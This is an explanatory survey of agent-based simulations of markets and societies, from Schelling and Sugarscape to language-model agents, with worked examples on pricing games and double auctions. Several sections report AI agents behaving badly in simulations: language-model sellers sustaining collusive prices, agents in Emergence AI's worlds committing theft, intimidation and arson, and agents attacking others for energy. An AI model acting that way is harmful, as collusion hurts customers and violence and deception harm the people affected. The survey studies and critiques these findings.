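# Simulated markets and societies of software agents, from early models to language-model agents

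## How simulated markets and societies are built and what they are for

A simulated market or society is a computer program in which many smaller programs, called agents, trade, compete or live side by side while a researcher records what happens to the group. Each agent observes part of its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal set by a person, such as selling above cost. Economists began building these models in the late 1950s, when Guy Orcutt simulated the decisions of individual households and a group at the Carnegie Institute of Technology programmed the decision routines of a real firm. Axtell and Farmer's *Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance* traces the field from there, through Thomas Schelling's model of segregated neighbourhoods, to simulations of whole housing markets. In the last few years, researchers have also built agents around large language models,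 the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

Such a simulation is called an agent-based model. The modeller programs each agent's behaviour but does not set group results such as the market price or the degree of segregation. The modeller then runs the simulation to see what results the agents' interactions produce.

### The parts of a simulation

Chupilkin (2026) built a small market in *Artificial Institutions* with eight agents, four buyers and four sellers, each of which can trade one unit per period. The buyers value the good at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and the sellers' costs are 30, 45, 65 and 85. A buyer who values the good at 100 and pays 60 earns 40.

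Agents interact under an institution, a set of rules that determines what each agent can do, what it sees, and what results from its actions. Chupilkin ran the same market under five institutions. In a call market, everyone submits a sealed bid or ask, and a clearing rule matches the highest bids with the lowest asks. In bilateral bargaining, the program pairs buyers and sellers at random, and each side makes one proposal. In two others, one side posts prices and the other accepts or rejects them. The fifth is a double auction, in which buyers post bids, sellers post asks, and a trade occurs when a bid meets an ask.

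What each agent knows is part of the institution, and modellers have to specify it explicitly. Here each agent knew its own value or cost and the public record of earlier periods. No agent knew the competitive equilibrium price, at which the quantity buyers want equals the quantity sellers offer. In this market, any price between 65 and 70 is an equilibrium. At 67, for example, three buyers want to buy and three sellers want to sell.

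Each market ran for five rounds. Chupilkin measured allocative efficiency, the gains from trade realised as a share of the largest possible gains. That maximum is 70 + 45 + 5 = 120, from matching the three highest-value buyers with the three lowest-cost sellers. With agents, values and costs held fixed, efficiency ranged from 56.4% under bilateral bargaining to 88.6% in the call market.

Most simulations involve chance, so a single run proves little. The program draws its random numbers from a generator that starts from a chosen number, called the seed, and the same seed and starting conditions normally reproduce a run exactly. Axtell and Farmer therefore compare each run to a small theorem that particular agents, with a given starting point and behavior, are sufficient to produce a particular outcome. To learn whether that outcome is typical, researchers run the model many times with different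 seeds.

The number of times researchers run a simulation depends on what each run costs. *Strategic Information Disclosure in Algorithmic Pricing* (2026), which uses a simple learning algorithm, reports 1,000 independent sessions for each configuration. Chupilkin ran ten markets for each pairing of a language model with an institution. Queries to language models cost far more than a few lines of arithmetic. Their results are also harder to reproduce, because a seed in the researcher's program does not fix what the model writes, and the company that hosts the model may change the model. Ten runs can give much confidence only in fairly large differences between conditions.

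### Two sellers and a pricing table

Much of the work on automated sellers builds on one small game, in which two sellers each choose a high or a low price without knowing the other's choice. The table gives their profits, with seller A's first.

| | B prices high | B prices low |
|---|---|---|
| **A prices high** | 10, 10 | 2, 15 |
| **A prices low** | 15, 2 | 6, 6 |

If B prices high, A earns 10 by pricing high and 15 by pricing low. If B prices low, A earns 2 by pricing high and 6 by pricing low. A therefore earns more by pricing low whatever B does. The same reasoning holds for B, so both price low and each earns 6. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no single agent gains by changing only its own. A pair of high prices is not an equilibrium, because either seller could gain 5 by undercutting the other. Both sellers would still prefer high prices, since each would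 earn 10 instead of 6, but their customers would be worse off.

Researchers use the Nash price as a benchmark. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues note in *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) that this price equals the cost of producing one more unit when the products are identical, and is higher than that cost when they differ. If prices stay above the Nash level, the sellers may have found a strategy that supports those prices, or they may have failed to learn.

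If the game is repeated and B answers an undercut by pricing low from then on, A gains 5 once and then loses 4 in every later round, so a patient seller may prefer to keep the price high. Game theorists have shown that a repeated game of this kind can have many equilibria, some close to competition and others close to monopoly. A good reason to simulate the sellers is that, as Bichler and colleagues point out, this theory establishes which outcomes sellers could sustain but not which one a particular pair of adapting sellers will reach.

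### Kinds of agent

A rule-based agent follows a fixed decision rule written by the modeller. Axtell and Farmer give the example of a firm that lowers its prices by 5% whenever its inventory exceeds a target. In the pricing game, a rule could be "charge whatever the rival charged last time". Rules take little computing power and are easy to inspect, so a researcher can usually trace an odd group result back to its source. Choosing a rule is hard because there are countless ways to be less than perfectly rational. Axtell and Farmer recall the economist Thomas Sargent's warning about getting lost in the "wilderness of bounded rationality".

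A learning agent changes its behaviour by trial and error. The commonest method in pricing studies is Q-learning. The agent keeps a table with one cell for every combination of a situation, called the state, and an action. The number in the cell, the Q-value, is the agent's current estimate of the profit, now and later, from taking that action in that state. As *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022) explains, the agent corrects a single cell after each round:

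$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here $s$ is the state, $a$ the action taken, $r$ the profit that followed and $s'$ the new state. The discount factor $\delta$ sets how much future profit counts, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far one round can move the estimate.

In the pricing game, a seller's state can be just the rival's last price, as in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025), which uses seven prices instead of two. Suppose the rival priced high last round, and the seller's table holds 50 for pricing low in this state and 60 for pricing high. The seller now prices low, the rival stays high, and the seller earns 15. Because the rival priced high again, the state is unchanged, and the best entry for the next move is still 60. With a discount factor of 0.9, the estimated value of pricing low from this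 round is 15 + 0.9 × 60 = 69. With a learning rate of 0.15, a common choice in this literature, the entry for pricing low becomes 0.85 × 50 + 0.15 × 69 = 52.85. That is still below 60, so a seller that follows its table will price high next.

The agent sometimes ignores its table and picks a price at random to find out what other prices would earn. It does this less often as it gains experience. In *Strategic Information Disclosure in Algorithmic Pricing*, the chance of a random price after $t$ rounds is $e^{-\beta t}$, with $\beta = 4\times10^{-6}$. That chance is about 37% after 250,000 rounds and still about 2% after a million, which is more experimentation than a real shop could realistically sustain.

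A language-model agent comes to the market already trained, on an enormous quantity of text. Its decisions come from a large language model that reads a prompt and writes a reply. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, ran pairs of such sellers for 300 periods at a time. In every period the program sends each seller's model a prompt with these parts:

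- the goal, in everyday language: set prices that maximise the user's profit in the long run;
- the cost of a unit, and a ceiling above which the price should not go;
- the market history for the last 100 periods, with both sellers' prices and the agent's own sales and profits;
- the plans and insights that the model wrote down for itself one period earlier;
- instructions for the reply.

The model writes out its reasoning, new plans and insights, and a price. The program calculates sales from the two prices, using a demand formula hidden from both sellers, and adds the results to the history before the next period begins. The model keeps no memory between calls, so its only record of the past is the history and its own notes. The sellers cannot exchange messages.

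Other experiments vary the same routine. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), each trader gets a fixed instruction and, each round, a new summary of the market and its own past. A buyer, for example, is told to pay as little as possible and never more than its private limit. *Machine Spirits* (2026) simulates an asset market with six agents over 50 steps. The agents see past prices and earnings and their own last two replies, then each returns a price forecast and a justification. The program computes the market price from all six forecasts.

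According to Bichler and colleagues, the two adaptive kinds of agent differ in how they adapt. A learning algorithm responds to a rival only by applying a fixed formula to past payoffs. A language model can generate a written prediction about the rival and act on it, for instance by passing up a profitable price cut because it predicts that the rival would cut prices in return. A language model also needs far less practice. In Bichler and colleagues' markets, algorithms that learned only from their own profits took between 100,000 and 10 million periods to settle near the competitive price.

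The drawback of this flexibility is that nobody can read the agent's decision rule. The wording of the prompt, the length of the history and the version of the model are all part of the agent, and changing any of them may change the result. Fish and colleagues collected their main data around the turn of 2024 with GPT-4, which OpenAI has long since surpassed. They later repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, and their main results held.

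### What the simulations are for

Researchers in agent-based computational economics, a field that the economist Leigh Tesfatsion did much to establish, build artificial economies to explain human ones. Tesfatsion described this in 2002 as growing economies from the bottom up, like a culture in a dish. The modeller sets up a population of agents, then watches it develop without intervening. *Diagon* (2026) connects this rule-based tradition with recent experiments that put language models into roles first designed for human subjects.

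A model of this sort has to resemble the people it represents, at least in aggregate. The NASDAQ stock exchange tested one around 2000, when American regulators ordered it to quote prices in cents instead of eighths and sixteenths of a dollar. The exchange commissioned an agent-based model of its market, calibrated on its private data, to forecast the effects. According to Axtell and Farmer, most of the forecasts came true.

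Engineers have also used markets of programs to share out scarce resources. In 1968 Ivan Sutherland described an auction for time on a shared computer. In 1988 Mark Miller and Eric Drexler proposed that pieces of software should buy processing time and storage from one another. In the best-known case of such market-based control, in the mid-1990s, Bernardo Huberman and Scott Clearwater of the Xerox research centre PARC used an auction to distribute cold air among 53 offices. An agent for each office offered to buy or sell cooling, and an auctioneer looked for the price that brought supply and demand closest together.

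Ygge and Akkermans (2011), in *Decentralized Markets versus Central Control*, rebuilt this market in a simulated building of 100 offices. They scored it as Huberman and Clearwater had, by how unevenly the offices missed their target temperatures. The market scored at least ten times better than independent thermostats, as its inventors had reported. Removing the agents' money did not change the result, and neither did fixing all the bid prices. When they removed the auction, the score improved another tenfold.

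The agents had succeeded because their bidding formulas contained the average temperature and average target of the whole building, which the independent thermostats did not have. An ordinary controller supplied with the same averages also beat the market about tenfold. The version without an auction had also benefited from a loophole in the scoring, under which a building would get a perfect score if every office were ten degrees too hot.

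Ygge and Akkermans found a market that worked with local information only. Suppose three offices want to change their cooling by +3, +1 and −1 units, but the total is fixed. Each agent reports how much it would take at every price, and the auctioneer picks the price at which the requests add up to zero. If the offices are alike, this subtracts the average request, 1, from each and leaves +2, 0 and −2. The price replaces the building-wide average, which no agent needs to know. Ygge and Akkermans proved that this market matches the well-informed controller exactly, provided that the agents take the price as given and no office has hit the limit of its cooling. A market can therefore do the work of central control, though this one did not do it better, and *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* adds that computational markets often need extensive tailoring by hand.

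A third group of researchers expects software agents to trade in real markets and wants to predict what will happen when they do. IBM's Information Economies project started with this expectation in the late 1990s. Jeffrey Kephart and Amy Greenwald modelled shopbots, programs that compare sellers' prices for a buyer. The project's automated sellers were prone to price wars. *Learning Nested Agent Models in an Information Economy* describes a similar project, a digital library in which agents bought and sold information. Outsiders could add their own agents, so the designers assumed that every agent was selfish. They also could not rely on the usual reasoning about supply and demand, because copying information costs almost nothing.

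The developments IBM anticipated have begun. Fish and colleagues report that airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted pricing tools based on generative AI. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) uses "sandbox economy" for linked digital markets in which AI agents deal with one another, and "permeability" for how much events inside and outside such markets affect each other.

The same result can be a success or a failure depending on which of these purposes the simulation serves. Chupilkin's bargaining pairs, for example, reached 56.4% efficiency. Someone who wants to explain human bargaining must check whether people in the same position also miss so many good trades. If people do much better, the simulation has failed, however sensible each agent looks. An engineer need not care what people would do and, with access to all the values and costs, could skip the market and use a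 short sorting program to pick the three best trades, for 100% efficiency. For a company about to let language models haggle on its behalf, the low efficiency is a useful finding, as long as the simulated agents run on the same model, prompt and history as the ones the company plans to deploy.

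## When a group outcome counts as emergent

A group outcome is emergent when it comes from the agents' interaction and nobody has written it into any one of them. For example, the efficiency of Chupilkin's markets is a property of the group rather than of any single trader, and it depends on the trading rules.

Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell, who built a well-known artificial society at the Brookings Institution in the 1990s, defined emergent phenomena as "stable macroscopic patterns arising from local interaction of agents". British philosophers of the 1920s, such as Samuel Alexander and C. D. Broad, had used the word in a stronger sense, for properties of a whole that nobody could deduce from its parts, even in theory. Epstein (1999), in *Agent-Based Computational Models And Generative Social Science*, pointed out that no simulation can produce emergence of that kind. Each run follows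 logically from the rules and starting conditions, so a person could in principle deduce anything the program generates. Epstein came to doubt whether the word was worth keeping.

The word "emergent" is still useful in the modest sense, as long as nobody takes it to mean "surprising". An outcome can be emergent even if everyone expected it, and a surprising outcome may not be emergent, because it can come directly from the prompt.

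### Three checks

Two other kinds of pattern are easy to mistake for emergence. The first is one the modeller writes in, such as a uniform price among 100 sellers programmed to charge 10. The second comes from a language model's training. Suppose 100 copies of one model each have to name a price, with no number in the prompt, and all of them answer 10. A single copy would have given the same answer, so the sellers would agree even if they had never interacted. Rule-based agents rarely cause this confusion, because researchers can read their rules, but it is a constant risk with language models, since a whole population often runs on one model.

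Three checks help to sort these cases:

- **The pattern is not in the rules or the prompt.** This includes the starting conditions and the list of actions that the program offers.
- **It vanishes when the agents act alone.** The researcher runs each agent by itself, pools the results and looks for the same pattern.
- **It changes with the way the agents interact.** The agents stay the same, but the researcher alters who meets whom, what they see or when they act.

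None of the checks is foolproof. Reading a language model's prompt cannot show whether a pattern came from interaction, because the model may have learned it from the many descriptions of shops, parties and feuds in its training text. Comparing different forms of interaction requires several runs of each. Many outcomes pass only in part, and for these it is more useful to ask how much of the pattern came from interaction than to give a yes or no.

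### Schelling's row

In *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, Schelling (1971) asked how far uncoordinated individual choices could separate two groups. The model needs no computer, and a row of eight agents, four of each kind, is enough to show how it works.

Each agent looks at the two agents directly beside it, or at just one if it is at an end of the row. It is content if at least half of these neighbors are of its own kind. A discontented agent moves to the nearest spot where it would be content, squeezing in between two others if necessary. The agents take turns from left to right.

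| Stage | Row |
|---|---|
| Start | X X O X O O X O |
| After the third agent moves | X X X O O O X O |
| After the seventh agent moves | X X X X O O O O |

At the start, the third, fourth, seventh and eighth agents are discontented. The third, an O, moves past one neighbour to join the pair of Os. This leaves the fourth agent, an X, next to another X, so it stays where it is. The seventh agent, an X, moves past three Os to join the other Xs, which leaves the O at the end of the row beside another O. After these two moves everyone is content and the groups are completely separate, although the row X X O O X X O O would also have satisfied all eight agents.

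Schelling used a row of 70 agents, 35 of each kind, in an order taken from a table of random digits. Each agent looked at four neighbours on either side and again required at least half of them to be like itself. At first, 26 agents were dissatisfied. Two rounds of moves satisfied everyone and left six clusters, with an average of 12 members. Of all neighbours, 81.5% were now of the same kind, and 30 of the 70 agents had no neighbour of the other kind. Schelling noted that alternating the two kinds along the row would also have satisfied everyone.

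The result was similar on a board of 208 squares. At the start, an average of 53% of neighbours in one group and 46% in the other were of the same group. In one of the final arrangements, these shares were about 83% and 80%.

Schelling's rule requires only that half of an agent's neighbours be of its own type, so the four-fifths share that results was not written into the rule. A lone agent has no neighbours to react to, and agents that ignored their neighbours would have no reason to sort themselves. The pattern also depends on the form of the interaction. When Schelling cut the neighbourhood from four agents on each side to three, the same starting row ended in ten clusters averaging seven members. Changing the order of moves made little difference.

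Limiting travel had a stranger effect. Schelling considered a small minority, 10 or 20% of the row, whose members could move only a short distance. Those who couldn't find a spot where half their neighbours were like them settled for three out of eight. They gathered around small groups that had formed by chance, and these groups then grew. Everyone ended up with at least half like neighbours, with less travel than if all had been free to go anywhere.

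Schelling's model does not show that real cities became segregated in this way. He left out organised discrimination and differences in income, and conceded that individual choice might be only the third most important cause. Segregation also does not reveal what residents wanted, because mild preferences can produce it as well as strong ones. More generally, Epstein argued that rules that generate a pattern are only a candidate explanation for it. For example, a well-known mathematical routine draws a lifelike fern by starting with the tip, then adding a few outer branches and a piece of root, but real ferns do not grow in that order.

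### Sugarscape

Epstein and Axtell's artificial society, Sugarscape, appeared in their 1996 book *Growing Artificial Societies*. Its agents live on a grid of 50 by 50 cells that wraps around, so an agent leaving on the right comes back on the left. Some cells hold sugar, up to 4 units each at two separate peaks surrounded by desert.

*Epstein and Axtell's Sugarscape* gives the exact rules for the version that produces unequal wealth. There are 250 agents. Each starts with 5 to 25 units of sugar and draws three lifelong traits at random:

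- vision, the number of cells it can see, from 1 to 6;
- metabolism, the sugar it burns per step, from 1 to 4;
- a maximum age, from 60 to 100 steps.

In each step, sugar first grows back by one unit in every cell that is below its capacity. Then the agents take turns in random order. Each agent moves to the free cell within its vision that has the most sugar, choosing the nearest if several tie, and takes all the sugar there. It then burns an amount of sugar equal to its metabolism. If it has none left, it dies, and a new agent with random traits appears somewhere on the grid.

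An agent might have 10 units, vision 3 and metabolism 2. It sees 1 unit in the next cell and 3 units in each of the two cells beyond. It moves two cells, collects 3, burns 2 and ends with 11. An agent with metabolism 4 would make the same move and end with 9.

Wealth soon becomes very uneven. In a replication for a textbook chapter, Runestone Academy's *Wealth Inequality*, the distribution hardly changes after about 200 steps. By then the median agent has about 20 units, a quarter of the agents have 10 or less, a quarter have 40 or more, and the richest has over 150. *Epstein and Axtell's Sugarscape* treats the model as a Markov chain, a process in which the chances of the next state depend only on the present one, and proves that the model can get from any state to any other. The long-run distribution of wealth is therefore the same whatever the starting positions, and one sufficiently long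 run is enough to find it.

Nobody set the distribution, but some of the inequality follows directly from the rules. An agent empties only one cell per step and no cell holds more than 4 units, so an agent with metabolism 4 can never save anything, while one with metabolism 1 can gain up to 3 units a step. About one newborn in four draws metabolism 4. Age adds to the gap, since an agent that gains 2 units a step will have saved 160 by the age of 80. If each of the 250 agents lived alone on its own grid, the pooled results would still include rich and poor agents.

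Stevenson (2021), in *Dynamics of Wealth Inequality in Simple Artificial Societies*, removed these built-in advantages from a similar foraging model. The agents were identical and the landscape offered them all the same opportunities, yet large inequalities still arose. Some of the simulated societies never settled down, and inequality was highest during their unsettled periods. Competition for food can therefore produce inequality without unequal traits, but we can't tell from this how much of the inequality in the original Sugarscape comes from competition and how much from unequal traits.

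Another Sugarscape pattern is a clearer case of emergence. *Complex Systems-Sugarscape*, the Centre for Interdisciplinary Science's guide to a later version of the program, describes crowds of agents moving diagonally across the grid, although no single agent can take a diagonal step. The effect disappears when the population is only about 100, so it depends on a crowd as well as the movement rule.

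Epstein and Axtell later added a second resource, spice, which agents also burn at individual rates. An agent with plenty of sugar and little spice can trade with a neighbour in the opposite position. They trade only if both gain, at a price that depends on how badly each needs the two goods. No agent knows or announces a price for the whole grid, but the prices of separate trades tend to cluster around a common level, although the agents never realise all the possible gains from trade. When Epstein and Axtell also let agents have children and influence each other's culture, prices stayed more volatile and drifted. A common price passes all three checks, since the rules do not contain it, a lone agent cannot produce it without anyone to trade with, and prices move differently when agents also affect each other in other ways.

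### A party in Smallville

With language-model agents, it is harder to tell what the designer has written in. In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) placed 25 of them in Smallville, a town in the style of the computer game *The Sims*. The agents ran on GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. A paragraph of text described each agent's job, character and relationships.

Park and colleagues wrote a program that gives the language model a memory. The program stores a sentence describing each event that an agent perceives. When the agent has to act, the program scores each stored sentence on how recently the agent used it, how important the model rated it on a scale from 1 to 10, and how closely it relates to the present situation. It then adds the three scores and puts the sentences with the highest totals into the prompt. Two or three times a day, the model also draws general conclusions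 from recent memories, such as that a student named Klaus is devoted to research, and the program stores those too.

In the best-known result, an agent named Isabella invited others to a Valentine's Day party at Hobbs Cafe, and they passed the news on. After two simulated days, 12 other agents had heard about the party, and five came. Park and colleagues checked the stored conversations and found that none of the 12 had made up the invitation.

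The designers wrote much of this into the setup. Isabella started with the intention of holding a party at the cafe on 14 February from 5 to 7 p.m. The description of another agent, Maria, included a crush on Klaus, and she invited him. The designers did not specify who would hear about the party or who would come. Of the seven agents who heard and stayed away, three cited other commitments, and four expressed interest but had made no plan to go.

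The spread of the news and the growth of acquaintance in the town both require more than one agent. The number of pairs who knew of each other rose from about 50 to about 222 out of a possible 300. But an agent with a party to prepare might well decorate the cafe on its own.

Park and colleagues describe another pattern that looked like a local custom. Many agents at first had lunch at the cafe, but some later switched to the bar, which the designers had meant for the evening. The researchers traced the change to the individual agents, which chose less suitable places as they learned about more of them, so one agent exploring the town alone could have made the same mistake.

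The agents' friendliness probably has a similar origin. Other agents suggested that Isabella add a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event to the party, and she rarely refused an idea. Park and colleagues suspected that the cause was instruction tuning, which trains a chatbot to follow requests. A researcher could test this by sending a single agent the same suggestions from a script. If it accepted them all, the harmony in Smallville would be weak evidence of a group effect.

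It is also unclear how much the party depended on who met whom. In their controlled comparisons, Park and colleagues removed parts of the agents' memory and planning and had people judge the interview answers of single agents. The results show that these parts make an agent more believable, but the comparisons did not test how the invitation would have spread if Isabella had worked somewhere with fewer visitors.

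*The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) extends this objection to much of the work since Smallville, in which designers built environments to draw out social behaviour. Its counterexample is Moltbook, a social network for agents only, which attracted hundreds of thousands of them in early 2026. Moltbook gave its agents a platform and instructions, but their interaction served no outside task. Some studies found little real social life there, while others reached the opposite conclusion.

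### A town that did not change its prices

*But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (2026) reports a longer experiment with more at stake for the agents. In a simulated version of Lakeside, a tourist district of Pokhara in Nepal, 100 language-model agents with memories earned wages, ran businesses and set prices. The simulation ran for up to 26 simulated weeks, while most such studies stop after one or two.

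When tourist demand rose twelvefold, business revenue rose by a factor of 4.62. About 50% more businesses were trading, and each took in about three times as much. In a textbook market, such a surge would also raise prices, and then wages as businesses competed for staff. Here the agents repriced only 0.3% of the 3,981 menu items, or about 12, and wages rose by a factor of 1.03, which is within the range of chance.

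The agents also held on to their money. The researchers gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 agents chosen at random. After 311 time steps, 96.7% of the money was still unspent.

The rise in revenue is weak evidence of emergence, because a single cafe with a fixed menu would also earn more if more tourists walked in. An adjustment of prices and wages across the town would have been stronger evidence, but it did not happen. The unchanging menus may not be a group effect either, because an agent running the only cafe in town might also leave its prices alone. How to interpret them also depends on how the program presents the choice. If agents must set a price every day, an unchanged menu is a repeated decision, but if the old menu stays in force until an agent thinks of changing it, the program's default makes inaction more likely.

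Another result suggests that habit played a large part. A purely social action, which the agents could select as a tool, failed 94 to 97% of the time, while the economic tools worked about 96% of the time. Even so, the agents showed no measurable shift away from the social action. A Q-learning agent would soon have used it much less. The failure rate was the same with two families of language models, so it was not specific to one model.

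With little repricing or spending, the agents' wealth ranking barely changed over two weeks. The rank correlation, which is 1 if everyone keeps the same place, was 0.964. The researchers describe the distribution as nearly frozen over that period. A study that ended after two weeks, as many do, could easily have reported a rigid class structure as an emergent feature of the town, when the agents had had too little time to change places.

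### The worlds with crime

The most widely reported simulated societies of 2026 came from the company Emergence AI. Its *Emergence World* describes five parallel worlds of ten agents each, intended to run for 15 days. All five had the same roles, rules and starting conditions. Four worlds each ran on a single language model, and the fifth used a mix of them. The rules prohibited theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding. Agents lost energy over time and died if they did not act to earn more.

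| Model | Recorded crimes | Fate of the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683, still rising at the end | all ten survived |
| Mixed | 352 | seven died |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 in about four days | early collapse |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | all died within seven days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | all ten survived |

Ranking the models by total crimes is misleading because the worlds lasted for different lengths of time. Gemini's agents committed about 46 crimes a day, and so did Grok's until their world ended. GPT-5-mini's agents did badly too, neglecting the actions they needed to stay alive.

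Nobody instructed the agents to commit crimes, but the program gave them ready-made tools for punching, intimidation and arson, alongside waving and hugging, and made energy scarce. Listing a tool may well prompt a language model to use it. A smaller experiment raises the same difficulty. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), agents in a world modelled on Sugarscape had no stated goal of survival, but the prompt told them that they could attack and kill others to take their energy. Milder wordings, such as "attack" alone, produced similar behaviour. This rules out the word "kill" as the cause, but the agents may still have attacked because the prompt listed attacking as an option.

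The better evidence for emergence in Emergence AI's worlds comes from the agents that ran on Claude. They committed no crimes in a world of their own, but committed crimes including theft and intimidation in the mixed world. The model and the rules were the same in both worlds, and only the other agents differed. Emergence AI suggests that the Claude agents picked up bad norms from their neighbours. They may also have been responding to attacks, or to shortages that the others had caused. To tell these explanations apart, one could put Claude agents into a world with the same shortages but no criminal neighbours. Emergence AI says it is not making causal claims about the models.

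In the Claude world, agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% of the votes were in favour. The agents could have built up a consensus through their interactions, or they could all have been running on a model that tends to approve proposals. Showing the same proposals to a single agent in isolation would help to distinguish these explanations.

Gizmodo's *Researchers Put AI Models in Charge of a Simulated Society* noted that Emergence AI's experiment does not seem to define a crime. This matters because the forbidden acts include deception and hoarding, which are harder to count than fires. In a newsletter commentary, aigovernancelead objected to the engineered tools and incentives, the small populations and the role of chance. Emergence AI did run each world several times and found the same broad outcome each time, but its published figures come from one run that it considered representative.

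The company's explanation for the crimes is also doubtful. According to Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, the researchers believe that the agents turned to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities. But Grok's agents committed 183 crimes in only four days. Other researchers can investigate this, since the company's longer paper, *Emergence World* (2026), comes with the prompts, logs and configurations.

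Calling any of these populations a society is a further claim. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) proposes four properties that a society of agents must have, and argues from examples that a system lacking any one of them falls short of a society. It leaves open whether the four are enough. It treats social behaviours as secondary effects that may emerge once the properties are in place. By that standard, a crime wave among ten agents could emerge from their interaction and still be weak evidence about societies.

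## Whether trading rules or traders make a market efficient

Chupilkin kept the agents the same and changed the trading rules, and efficiency changed a good deal. Economists have also run the reverse experiment, keeping the rules the same and changing the traders. They have tried people, programs that bid at random, programs that learn and, most recently, language models. If all these traders do equally well, the rules probably explain the result.

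Most of this work uses the double auction. In the continuous version, which stock exchanges use, traders can post or accept a price at any time while the market is open. The sealed version works like Chupilkin's call market.

### Smith's market

*An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior* (Smith, 1962) describes the standard test market, which Smith ran in a classroom with 11 buyers and 11 sellers. Each buyer got a card showing the most they could pay for one unit, and each seller got a card showing the least they could accept. On both sides the limits ran from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents. Nobody saw anyone else's card. Traders raised a hand and called out a price, and anyone on the other side could accept it. After a trade, the buyer and seller dropped out until the next trading period, when everyone started again with the same card.

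At $2.00, six buyers are willing to buy and six sellers are willing to sell, so $2.00 is the competitive equilibrium. Matching the six highest buyers with the six lowest sellers gives the largest possible gains:

| Buyer's limit | Seller's limit | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| $3.25 | $0.75 | $2.50 |
| $3.00 | $1.00 | $2.00 |
| $2.75 | $1.25 | $1.50 |
| $2.50 | $1.50 | $1.00 |
| $2.25 | $1.75 | $0.50 |
| $2.00 | $2.00 | $0.00 |
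| **Total** | | **$7.50** |

The price of a trade only divides the gain between buyer and seller, so it does not affect the total. Allocative efficiency therefore depends on who trades.

A market can lose gains when a worthwhile trade doesn't happen or when the wrong people trade. If the $2.25 buyer and the $1.75 seller never find each other, the market misses a trade worth 50 cents, and efficiency falls to 7.00/7.50, or 93%. The second kind of loss is harder to spot. Suppose the buyer with a limit of $1.75 buys early from the cheapest seller for $1.50, and the $2.25 buyer gets nothing. Both parties to the early trade are better off and the number of trades is unchanged, but the unit has gone to someone who values it 50 cents less, so efficiency is again 93%. Smith pointed out an extreme case in which the $3.25 buyer trades with the $3.25 seller, the $3.00 buyer with the $3.00 seller, and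 so on down the list, producing 11 trades and no gains.

In Smith's fourth period, the six buyers and six sellers who should have traded all did, but so did one buyer with a limit below $2.00 and one seller with a limit above it, making seven trades instead of six. The extra buyer valued the unit at $1.75 at most and the extra seller had a cost of at least $2.25, so efficiency was no higher than 93%, although every trader respected the limit on their card.

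Smith was mainly interested in prices. To measure how far they strayed from the equilibrium price $p_0$, he used a coefficient of convergence:

$$\alpha = 100 \times \frac{d}{p_0}, \qquad d = \sqrt{\frac{(p_1-p_0)^2 + \dots + (p_n-p_0)^2}{n}}$$

Here $p_1$ to $p_n$ are the prices of the period's $n$ trades, and $d$ is their typical distance from the equilibrium price. The coefficient fell from 11.8 in the first period to 3.5 in the fifth, so a typical price went from about 24 cents away from $2.00 to about 7 cents away. Edward Chamberlin had run a similar experiment in 1948, but his buyers and sellers walked around and haggled in pairs. Prices there were volatile, and the traders realised only part of the possible gains. Smith's two main changes to the rules were that everyone heard every offer and that the market repeated.

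### Traders with zero intelligence

Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, tested how much human traders contribute to a market's efficiency. They ran computerised double auctions with people, then replaced the people with two versions of a "zero-intelligence" program that quoted random prices. The unconstrained version ignored its limit, so it could easily trade at a loss. In the constrained version, a buyer drew a random price between zero and its limit, and a seller drew one between its cost and a fixed ceiling. Neither version had a memory or a strategy for getting a good price.

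Niu and Parsons (2009), in *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design*, reprint the average efficiency, in per cent, for each of the five markets:

| Market | Human traders | Constrained programs | Unconstrained programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 90.0 |
| 2 | 99.1 | 99.2 | 90.0 |
| 3 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 76.7 |
| 4 | 99.1 | 98.2 | 48.8 |
| 5 | 90.2 | 97.1 | 86.0 |

The constrained traders averaged nearly 99% and easily beat the humans in the fifth market. The unconstrained traders reached 90% in only two markets. Their results vary so much because they accept trades that destroy value, and how much they destroy depends on the limits the researchers assign. In Smith's market, the buyers' limits and the sellers' limits add up to the same sum, so the total gains would be zero if unconstrained traders continued until all 11 pairs had traded.

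The constrained traders do well partly because they get many attempts. In Chupilkin's best pair, the buyer values the good at 100 and the seller's cost is 30. If neither quotes above 100 and each draws one random price, the bid reaches the ask only 35% of the time. If they draw fresh prices ten times, they have a 98.7% chance of trading at least once.

Random bids also help to sort the traders. In Smith's market, the buyer who values the good at $3.25 bids above $1.50 in 54% of its draws, compared with 14% for the buyer who values it at $1.75. Buyers who value the good most therefore tend to trade first, even without a strategy.

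### Whose rule is the ban on losses?

Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency of a double auction comes largely from its structure, whatever the traders' motives, intelligence or capacity to learn. The argument has three premises:

1. Constrained traders do not plan, learn or pursue profit.
2. Markets made up of them are about as efficient as markets of people under the same rules.
3. The ban on trading at a loss is part of the market, not of the trader.

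The table supports the second premise. The argument depends mostly on the third, because efficiency fell as low as 48.8% without the ban.

Gode and Sunder describe the ban on loss-making trades as a budget constraint, which the market imposes by stopping buyers from spending money they do not have. Gjerstad and Shachat reject this in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*. They argue that an exchange can stop a buyer from bidding more cash than she has brought, but its organisers do not know what the good is worth to her and have no reason to care whether she has brought more than that. To enforce the ban, they would have to question buyers about their values, search them and confiscate the surplus money. Refusing to buy at a loss is therefore the trader's own behaviour, which economists call individual rationality. On this reading, the gap between the two kinds of random trader shows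 that behaviour matters a great deal.

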